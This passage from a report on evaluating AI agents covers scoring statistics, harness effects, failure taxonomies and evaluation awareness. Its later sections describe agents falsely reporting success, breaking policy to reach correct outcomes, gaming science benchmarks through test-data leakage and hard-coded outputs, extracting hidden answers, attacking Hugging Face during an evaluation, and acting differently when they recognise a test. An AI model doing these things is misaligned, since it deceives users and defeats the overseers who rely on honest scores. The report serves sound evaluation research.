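where T is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of their success rates. With 100 tasks and ten trials each, Agent A's standard error is about 1.4 points, and Agent B's is 4.3. More trials of the same tasks would reduce Agent A's standard error but not Agent B's, because Agent B gets the same result every time. Reducing Agent B's would take more tasks.

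This formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger body of work, which is what most readers want to know about. If a reader cares only about those 100 tasks, Agent B's score has no uncertainty.

The standard errors in the worked case assume that every trial is independent. If several trials share a task, the evaluator can use a *cluster bootstrap* instead. This means drawing whole tasks at random with replacement, keeping all their trials and human grades, and recalculating the corrected rate. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

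*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar method for a different problem. A model classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. All the pairs came from reviews of 82 scientific papers, so the study resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also randomly varied the model's sensitivity and specificity, because these were estimated from only 164 human-labelled pairs. It then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to each result, so the final interval included both sources of error.

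When two agents have done the same tasks, it is better to subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and then average the differences. This removes the variation the agents share because some tasks are hard for both.

### Partial credit

When a trial has several graders, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Anthropic describes three options. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two. For a refund, a weighted total would be risky, because a polite agent could pass even if it sent the money to the wrong person. A mixture could require the right refund and the customer's consent, then award points for clarity and tone.

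Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies her identity but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the start.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports partial credit alongside the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. It has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Code verifies most of them, and model graders account for 11.5% of the total score. If sᵢ is the share of credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, the scores, as *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them, are

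partial score = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in the original study, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. The two measures can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% vs. 48.9%) but fully completed fewer tasks (13.0% vs. 18.2%). An agent that fills in the whole expense claim but doesn't submit it may earn most of the credit, even though the employee won't be paid.

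OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. According to the website Tabbit, OpenAI's table labels this as a partial score on the offline tasks in the benchmark's August 2026 release, so it is not comparable with the earlier 20.6%, which is the share of tasks completed. *RSIAgent* gives the size of the offline set as 82 of the 108 tasks. The closest earlier figure is the partial score of 54.8%, though it comes from a different set of tasks and an earlier release.

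Astra's partial score is also a poor measure of how many tasks it completed. Since each completed task adds a full point to the sum, the completion rate can't be higher than 72.6%. It could be far lower, as it was for every agent in the original study.

### The harness behind the score

Even with the same tasks and the same scoring rule, a model can get very different results from different agent harnesses. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model has two scores:

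| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its internal reasoning state, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

A reader who saw only one of these scores would think either that the model fails more than a third of the benchmark or that it has practically solved it. The Standard harness score is better for comparing models if other companies' models run on that harness too. The 99.9% is a better guide for a customer whose own software will preserve the model's reasoning in the same way. Comparing a score from one company's best harness with a score from another's standard harness is misleading if the whole difference is attributed to the models.

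Smaller choices also matter. In the original OSWorld 2.0 results, Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of tasks when it could make several tool calls per step, up from 13.9%, while its partial score barely changed. The difference is about five tasks, so some of it may be chance. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) changes more of the setup. Its agent can run shell commands on the computer, whereas the benchmark's main baselines typically rely on the screen, mouse and keyboard. It also uses the agent's own model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to play the user and do the model-based grading, while the original study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Differences between the two studies' scores therefore can't be attributed to the agent alone.

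The evaluation harness can also determine whether an answer counts. Zheng and Hsu found that LAMBDA often ended its replies with suggestions for further analysis instead of a clear result. Their software then asked it for a single number, up to twice. These follow-ups were used on 98 of the 153 tasks, and the share of trials that passed rose from 16% to 46%. In most of the cases that passed only after the extra question, the model grader had previously been unable to find any answer. A user might well ask the same question, but a program that uses LAMBDA's first reply would get results closer to 16%.

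A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the harness and its version, the tools, what the model remembers between steps, the limits on time and money, and any extra prompts. Anthropic advises that the evaluated agent work roughly as it does in production. When a company changes the harness, it should treat the agent as new and have people grade a new sample, because the change may affect the automated grader's mistakes as well as the agent's.

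## Classifying how agents fail

A success rate doesn't show a developer what to repair. Two versions of a shop's agent might each fail one refund in five, one because it misreads the returns policy and the other because it stops before making the last tool call. To tell them apart, somebody has to read transcripts and sort the failures into *failure modes*, recurring ways of failing that different reviewers can recognise from a definition.

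### Reading transcripts and drafting categories

Classifying failures starts with a random sample of failed trials. Each reader reads whole transcripts and describes what went wrong in their own words, because readers who start from a list of categories tend to find the failures it lists. They then group their notes, name each group and write a definition, with an example and a similar case that doesn't belong. Several people label the same transcripts independently and discuss their disagreements. They then reword, merge or split the categories and label again.

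The sample has to be large enough to include the less common failures. If a failure mode accounts for a share p of all failures, the chance that n random transcripts of failed runs contain no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 transcripts, this chance is about 8% for a mode that accounts for one failure in 20, and 36% for one that accounts for one in 50. In practice, reviewers usually stop when new transcripts no longer produce new categories.

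Once people agree on the labels, a model can label the remaining transcripts, and people check a sample of its labels for each category. The check should use transcripts that played no part in revising the definitions, because people who have discussed 50 transcripts until they agreed will naturally agree about those 50.

### Symptom, decisive error and cause

Suppose an office agent has to add up the refunds a shop paid in September and save the total in a report. The correct total is $3,905.

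| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries a table called `refund` | An error, because no such table exists |
| 2 | Lists the tables | The list includes `refunds` |
| 3 | Adds up the rows with a September `date` | $4,310 |
| 4 | Writes $4,310 in the report | The file is saved |
| 5 | Tells the user that the report is ready | |

In this database, `date` is the day of the order and `paid_on` is the day of the refund. The symptom is the wrong total in the report at step 4. The agent's first mistake is the wrong table name at step 1, but it recovers straight away. The *decisive error* is the choice of column at step 3, which makes the total wrong.

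The transcript doesn't establish what caused the agent to pick that column. The agent may habitually take the first column that looks right, or the column's name may be so misleading that most people would make the same mistake. The first problem calls for a better prompt and the second for a clearer column name. A reviewer who filed the trial under "wrong total" would group it with arithmetic mistakes, which need yet another fix.

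Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take a failed trial, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, and leave the earlier steps alone. If the trial would then succeed, the mistake was decisive. A trial may have several decisive errors, so they choose the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

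Whether a step counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are also corrected. Taken literally, that would make step 1 decisive in the refund report, since a trial with the right table name and no later mistakes would succeed. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding decisive errors, instead lets the trial continue from the corrected state. The agent would then still choose the wrong column at step 3, so step 1 would not be decisive.

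### Finding the decisive step

To test whether models can find decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require research. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, which took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the same websites to check whether the information was there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

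Zhang and colleagues then tried having a model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one hand-designed system, the best result for naming the step was 8.77%. Naming the agent is easier partly because an agent may act many times in a log. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a model can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right.

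Doubtful labels can't explain most of these errors. Even if 30% of the experts' labels were wrong, a perfect method would still match the other 70%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer methods give them more help. *FALAT* (2026) traces how steps depended on one another before choosing one, and reports consistent gains on Who&When. AgentRx, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes it, first has a model write conditions that a correct trial should meet. It then checks every step against them and gives the grader a list of violations, so the grader has much less to work out from the raw log.

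*RecordRoute* (2026) also changes what counts as a right answer by allowing a set of acceptable agents and steps for each failure. This seems fairer when two mistakes are equally to blame, but the scores aren't comparable with those that require an exact match. Developers who use any of these methods should treat the suggested step as a place to start reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blaming the earliest error that the transcript can support, because even a complete record may fit several explanations.

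### Two published taxonomies

Cemri and colleagues introduced a well-known set of categories, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. Experts drew up its 14 failure modes from transcripts, and a model then labelled a larger collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts this collection at 1,642 transcripts from seven software frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups of modes: faults in the system's design, such as having no stopping condition; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring what another told it; and poor checking of results.

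MAST gives reviewers a useful vocabulary, but it doesn't fit every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise there because the agents share no process. Other failures, such as an agent never discovering that another could have helped, have no MAST equivalent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore advises developers to derive their first categories from their own system's transcripts.

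Transcripts of conversations also leave out failures that show only in the files an agent produces. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in scientific research in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built 100 tasks from published work and ran each with eight combinations of model and harness, for a total of 800 trials averaging 92 steps. Each agent got a summary of earlier findings and an unresolved problem, then had to plan, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Some reports claimed results that the agent's own code didn't produce, or described methods that the logs showed it had never run.

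Fei and colleagues classify each failure by the stage where it appears and by its underlying cause, with 45 patterns in all. Three experts independently labelled 50 of the trials, then revised the categories until they agreed. After five rounds, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.85. To label all 800 trials, the team built a grading agent that could open the code, logs and data and run programs. It had to cover every stage and give evidence for each problem, such as a line in a log. On the 50 trials that the experts had labelled, it did much better than a model that read the transcript once:

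| Grader | Precision | Recall | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the transcript | 70.2% | 63.5% | 0.53 |
| Agent that opens the work | 85.4% | 80.7% | 0.75 |

Recall rose by 17.2 points. Fei and colleagues attribute the gain to file access, but the grading agent also had a detailed rubric, a list of rules against common misjudgements, and a checker that rejected thin analyses. Testing a model with the same rubric but no files would show how much each part contributed. The team had also used these 50 trials to refine the categories, so both graders might do worse on new trials.

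The grading agent's errors partly cancel out in totals. Using the earlier formula, recall divided by precision, it would report about 94% as many failures as the experts did. The count for any one pattern may still be unreliable, because the grader may report some patterns too often and others too rarely. Fei and colleagues are less confident about the patterns that require judging how well the agent reflected on its work. This weakens their main conclusion, that agents lack the ability to check their results and question their approach.

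They also conclude that the models are at fault, not the harnesses, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But each model ran in only one harness, six of them in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. The three harnesses could share a weakness, so separating the two explanations would require running the same model in several harnesses and changing how they prompt it to check its work.

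### Testing a suspected cause

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test an explanation for an agent's failure instead of only assigning a label. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required file. The calculation may have been too hard, the save may have failed, or the agent may have stopped too early. If the transcript suggests that it stopped too early, ProbeAgent builds new tasks, called siblings, that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. One sibling might ask the agent to query a database and save the result in a different format.

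ProbeAgent tries out each new task with a reference solution and an agent that does nothing, and a separate model reviews the task for missing requirements and shortcuts. The same agent then attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether it made the same mistake. With at least three siblings, the verdict depends on how many of them brought the mistake back:

| Siblings in which the mistake recurs | Verdict |
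|---|---|
| At least two-thirds | Agent behaviour |
| Some, but fewer than two-thirds | Weak evidence |
| None | Specific to the first task |

The first verdict is easier to reach than it sounds, because the agent makes three attempts at each sibling and one recurrence is enough. If it makes the mistake in a share q of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a sibling counts with probability

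1 − (1 − q)³

For q = 20%, this is 49%, and the chance that at least two of three siblings count is 48%. A mistake the agent makes in only one attempt in five could therefore easily look like settled behaviour.

If an agent keeps choosing the wrong date column in sibling tasks whose databases also have two date columns, the mistake is clearly not an accident of the first task, but the second column may not be the cause. To test that, a developer should also run matching tasks with only one date column. If the totals are still wrong, something else is causing the error.

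Across 22 combinations of model and harness, Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes, such as planning a necessary call but never making it. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent assigned to failures, and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. The descriptions are therefore fairly accurate, but there is one for every 2.3 failures, so a developer would probably have to combine many of them before deciding what to fix first.

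Another way to test a cause is to change one part of the setup and rerun the same tasks. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with tool definitions in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They merged, split and renamed tools, or spread one action over several calls, while keeping the possible actions and final states the same. In one version, the agent had to look up the available methods and their arguments before using them. The success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 77% with the original tools to 7% with this version. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain this procedure raised the rate to 52%, so a developer who had read only the transcripts might have blamed the model for a problem that a prompt change could largely fix. The type of failure also depended on the tools. Merged tools mostly led to rejected calls that agents couldn't recover from, while the lookup version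 led to accepted calls with wrong values.

### Labels that agree but may be wrong

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that a task lacks essential information and ask for it. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted more than 3,600 failed trials into categories such as wrong parameters, wrong goals and unfinished work. When it labelled trials again, the new labels agreed with the earlier ones at a kappa of 0.928.

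That figure shows only that the labels are repeatable. A grader that confuses two categories in the same way every time would score a perfect 1. Trinh and colleagues also compared random samples with human judgement and adjusted the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreement, but they give no figure for this comparison. They measured the errors of another model in the benchmark, which determines whether an agent's question deserves an answer. That model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91% against labels from two annotators, with a third settling disagreements. The failure labels need to be tested against human labels in the same way.

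Some of the categories also contain very few trials. Trinh and colleagues report that, on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually likely to recognise that its answer was wrong and submit it anyway. It did so in 9 of its 20 "alignment" failures (45%), compared with 4 of 22 (18%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the agents could ask for help, the share was 40% for Claude and 35% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This is weak evidence for what the paper calls "stable behavioral fingerprints".

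Rules written as code avoid some of these problems, but they can be hard to check. Liu and colleagues' program assigned each failed trial to the first of seven modes whose rule it met, so a trial that both broke a required procedure and hit the turn limit counts only under the limit. To audit the labels, the researchers had three other models classify 150 failed trials into the same seven modes without seeing the program's labels.

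At least two models agreed on a label for 132 of the 150 trials (88%). But no model ever chose either of two failure modes, an incorrectly opened or closed transaction and a rejected call from which the agent never recovered. The program had assigned 45 trials to these two modes, using signals that the audit had hidden from the models. It had assigned only 105 trials to the other five modes, so in at least 27 trials, at least two models agreed on a label that contradicted the program's.

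The audit therefore gives no evidence for or against the labels in those two modes. A fair test would have shown the graders whether the environment had rejected a call. For the other five modes, the program's label matched the majority in 77% of cases. Liu and colleagues sensibly use the labels to compare large groups of failures rather than to explain individual trials. They also acknowledge that agreement with other models doesn't replace human checks.

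### Reporting success after failing

Some failures deserve their own count because the user can't see them. Advani found that nearly half of the failed retail and airline trials in τ²-bench ended with a false claim of success. Calculated from Advani's counts, that is about one in ten of all trials in those two domains, which is the more useful figure for a shop that wants to know how many customers would be misled. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

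Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a test with simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. The agents write "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on how they phrase a message. They claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures. That figure excludes agents that stopped without reporting anything and two agent designs that always report success. Many of the false claims came after the agent had read data repeatedly without changing anything.

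Model graders were poor at spotting false success. Advani measured this with AUROC, the chance that a grader rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of five models reached 0.64 on τ²-bench, with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the graders the full task specification didn't help. A simple program trained on word patterns in labelled trials scored about 0.83 on new tasks.

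Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of trials for review, the program finds 72% of false successes and the best model finds 13%. This comparison is biased against the model, because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's sample but about 45% of the model's. Flagging 10% of the model's sample could find at most 22% of its false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on these shares, so they are better evidence that the program did well. Even so, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline trials and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

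In a test, the code check already has the final database, so the evaluator can compare each agent's closing claim with the outcome without using either method, and report how many failures the agent announced as successes. In a live shop, where nobody has prepared the right answer, a program can still check whether a message such as "your refund is done" follows a successful refund call.

### Reaching the right outcome by breaking a rule

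The opposite problem is what Cao and colleagues call a *corrupt success*, a trial that passes because the final database is right even though the agent broke a rule or misled the customer. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each, and applied six further checks to the passes. The agent had to respect the customer's wishes, answer direct questions, obey the policy, describe it accurately, report data accurately, and claim only actions it had taken. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the passes failed at least one check. The share of tasks that an agent passed all four times was 18% to 58% before these checks and 2% to 24% after them.

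These figures depend heavily on the grader, GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents. If it favoured its own work, GPT-5's share of corrupt successes would look too small. Requiring six passes also lets small errors add up. A grader that wrongly failed a sound trial on each check 5% of the time, independently, would call

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

of sound successes corrupt. That is close to the lowest figure in the study. It can't account for the highest ones, and Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand, but the size of the problem would be clearer if people had measured the grader's false alarms on each check.

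### When to grade the procedure

Anthropic's advice against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls is right when only the outcome matters and the grader can check every important part of it. For example, an agent that reads an order twice has done nothing wrong, though the developer may want to record the cost of the extra call.

Graders need to check an agent's procedure as well as the outcome when a rule protects somebody and breaking it leaves no trace in the final state. An agent that refunds the right amount without verifying the caller's identity will get the right result whenever the caller is honest. Research tasks need a procedure check too, since a correct figure in a report isn't evidence of anything if the agent never ran the experiment. The product itself can also have faults that an outcome check doesn't cover. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected many patches that passed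 every test. Catching those faults would take a better check of the product, and grading the procedure wouldn't help.

Designers who grade procedure should check only the rules that matter and let the agent choose how to do the rest of the task. The evaluator can then report the share of trials with the right outcome and the share that also followed the rules. If the second share is much lower, people should read some of the trials that had the right outcome but were marked as breaking the rules before blaming the agent, since Cao and colleagues found that the benchmark itself had contradictory scoring and omitted legitimate routes.

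Designers can sometimes make a task's outcome depend on whether the agent followed the right procedure. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail normally gets the same grade as one that asks for it. Trinh and colleagues avoided this by removing three to five details from each task, all with too many possible values to guess. They kept a task only if models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the details, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. Because guessing rarely worked, the final check could show whether the agent had found out the missing details, without anyone grading its questions.

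## Agents that exploit the grader or recognise the test

An agent can behave in ways that make its score a poor predictor of its performance at work, even when the test is carefully designed. It may get a passing grade without solving the task, which is called *grader exploitation*. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and act differently than it would with a real customer.

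### Accidental and deliberate shortcuts

Some agents take a shortcut without showing any sign that they noticed it, like the do-nothing agent that passed τ-bench's impossible airline tasks. A shortcut is deliberate if the transcript shows that the agent recognised it was forbidden, or that it wasn't the task the agent had been given, and took it anyway.

Accidental and deliberate shortcuts both produce false passes, so either kind calls for correcting the score and repairing the test. A deliberate shortcut is also a warning about the agent. An agent that searches for hidden answers during a test might, in real use, switch off a failing check instead of fixing the bug.

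Intent is often hard to establish. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve on the best published models in various sciences. In a pilot study, they found severe gaming in five of 12 tasks. Agents reported results for only a favourable part of the data, used the test data to make choices, changed how the score was calculated, or wrote the final outputs directly into the program. They point out that none of this requires bad intent, because the code released with scientific papers often lacks a clear definition of the score or a fixed boundary between training and test data. Inventing a measure because the paper never defined one is a different kind of mistake from copying old predictions and presenting them as new.

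Limiting how much a model reasons is unlikely to stop it from exploiting tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak tendency for models to do so more often when they reasoned more, and the size of the effect differed substantially between models.

Faulty tasks can make deliberate exploitation more likely. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, unless the grader gives credit for reporting that the task can't be done.

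### How to score a trial with cheating

Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to count it, and this decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

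The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What the model achieves by permitted means when it is able to cheat |
| Not at all: METR discards the trial | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | What the model achieves in the trials where it doesn't cheat |
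| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | What the model can get past the graders |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent runs 100 trials, solving 40 honestly, failing 30 honestly and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 of 70) if the evaluator discards those trials, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the 30 tasks the agent would have solved if it had been unable to cheat, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

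Discarding the trials where the agent cheated amounts to assuming that it would have solved 57% of those tasks too. That is reasonable only if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. If agents cheat more on tasks they can't solve, 57% is too high.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure penalises the model on tasks it might have been able to solve honestly. Discarding the trials in which it cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval is very wide. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. All three figures also depend on detection, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule.

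METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour estimate therefore applies to one setup. To judge the model's overall ability, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post for publication, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

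For a company that wants to use an agent, counting cheating as failure usually gives the most relevant figure, because a cheated task leaves the work undone. The evaluator should also publish the number of trials with cheating and the results under the other scoring rules. It is better to close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks, because this shows how the agent performs without it.

### Keeping the score out of the agent's hands

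After their pilot study, Zhong and colleagues redesigned the procedure so that the agent doing the research could neither see the test data nor calculate its own final score. They first reproduced each published result, fixed the division of the data, and had two reviewers check the setup. Each run then had three stages, with a different agent in each:

1. The research agent gets the paper, the code, and the training and validation data. It has 12 hours to improve the model and then submits its work.
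2. An evaluation agent runs the submission on the test data, in a separate environment, using a standard scoring program.
3. An auditing agent reads the full logs of both earlier stages, compares suspicious passages with the code, and returns a verdict of "clean" or "compromised".

The auditor found no gaming in any of the main runs. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the research agents, so Zhong and colleagues had models from three companies audit 40 of the runs again, and all 120 verdicts were "clean".

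The researchers gave the same three models the five pilot transcripts with known gaming to test whether the auditors could recognise cheating at all. Every auditor flagged every case, and human reviewers who read the resulting 15 reports agreed with the verdicts. Reviewers also agreed with the verdicts in all 15 reports they sampled from the main runs.

The agreement is perfect but covers very few cases. An auditor that misses 45% of cheating would still catch all five cases about 5% of the time. The five cases were also severe, so they are weak evidence of how well the auditor catches subtler cheating. For the clean runs, Zhong and colleagues describe inspecting the auditors' reports. A person who reads only the report can't notice what the auditor left out.

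The main runs also differed from the pilot in several ways, including cleaner code and test data that the agent couldn't reach. The study therefore supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show how much the audit added. Evaluators who adopt the procedure can test their own auditor more thoroughly by planting exploits of varying subtlety in otherwise honest transcripts and counting how many it finds. They should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the auditor cleared.

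### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a real need or assessed a model. The score for a transcript is the share of answers that call it a test:

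P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". Li and colleagues then calculated the AUROC for telling tests from real use. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and within each company's models the newest did best.

Part of this comes from the mix of transcripts. Agent transcripts made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests, and the rest were chats. A rule that called every chat a test and every agent transcript real would score about 0.60. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also mattered, since all the models rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use.

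Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. It almost never called them tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked about their origin. A task can evidently look like real work and also look like part of a benchmark.

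Asking a model whether it is being tested probably overstates how often it recognises a test on its own, because the question raises the possibility. Asking could also understate recognition if the model hides that it has recognised the test, and Li and colleagues had no way to check for that.

Reading a model's reasoning for mentions of being tested avoids suggesting the idea to the model. In an experimental training run that OpenAI described in September 2025, the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates could rise because a model recognises more tests or because it mentions them more readily.

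Measured rates of test awareness also depend on what the grader counts. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and mentions of a sandbox. The rubric in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives its top score for an explicit statement of awareness, and at least 7 out of 10 if the model says it is playing a role. Neither rubric can detect awareness that the model doesn't state.

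Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in every model it could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model can contain this information without using it, and outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial models.

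Evaluators can also change the clues that might reveal a test and see what happens. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in a test environment. If a model recognises these trials as tests but not the original sessions, the environment probably contains clues that it is a test. This method can also miss awareness, because a model that recognises both versions as tests will show no difference between them.

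*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model can score low on one measure and high on another, so any claim that a model is "evaluation aware" needs to include the method used to measure it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

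Other evidence does show that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj reports on the Alignment Forum that the company Goodfire and AISI found that newer open models mention tests more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

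These findings may be compatible. If recognising a test influences a model before it writes anything about the test, changing the internal features will change its behaviour, but adding or deleting such a sentence will not. Suppressing a feature can also have side effects, so a good experiment compares it with random internal changes of the same size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* made this comparison, and the random changes did not reproduce the effects it found in open models.

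Simply comparing trials in which the model mentions a test with trials in which it doesn't is much weaker evidence. An odd request may make a model both suspicious and careful, even if the suspicion isn't what makes it careful.

Recognising that it is being tested doesn't always make an agent behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the request appears to have no real consequences. A test can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it would be in real use.

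### Replaying real conversations

Making tests more realistic can reduce recognition, but adding detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. An invented company with a full staff list and years of emails won't help much if the agent is asked to do something nobody would request.

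Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested models on real ChatGPT conversations rather than invented requests. The conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the model under test wrote the next reply. TraceDance uses a similar cut, but at moments where an agent went wrong, whereas Williams and colleagues sampled ordinary use at random.

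They compared replayed conversations with real ones and with conventional tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout. They asked the model whether each transcript came from a test, and searched its reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process:

| | Called a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
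|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | Within a factor of 2.6 | Within a factor of 2.6 |
| Alignment tests | 98.9% or more | 1.2% to 26.8% | 61.9% to 76.0% |
| Ability tests | 98.9% or more | None found | 0.84% or more |

Many of the real conversations that the model called tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

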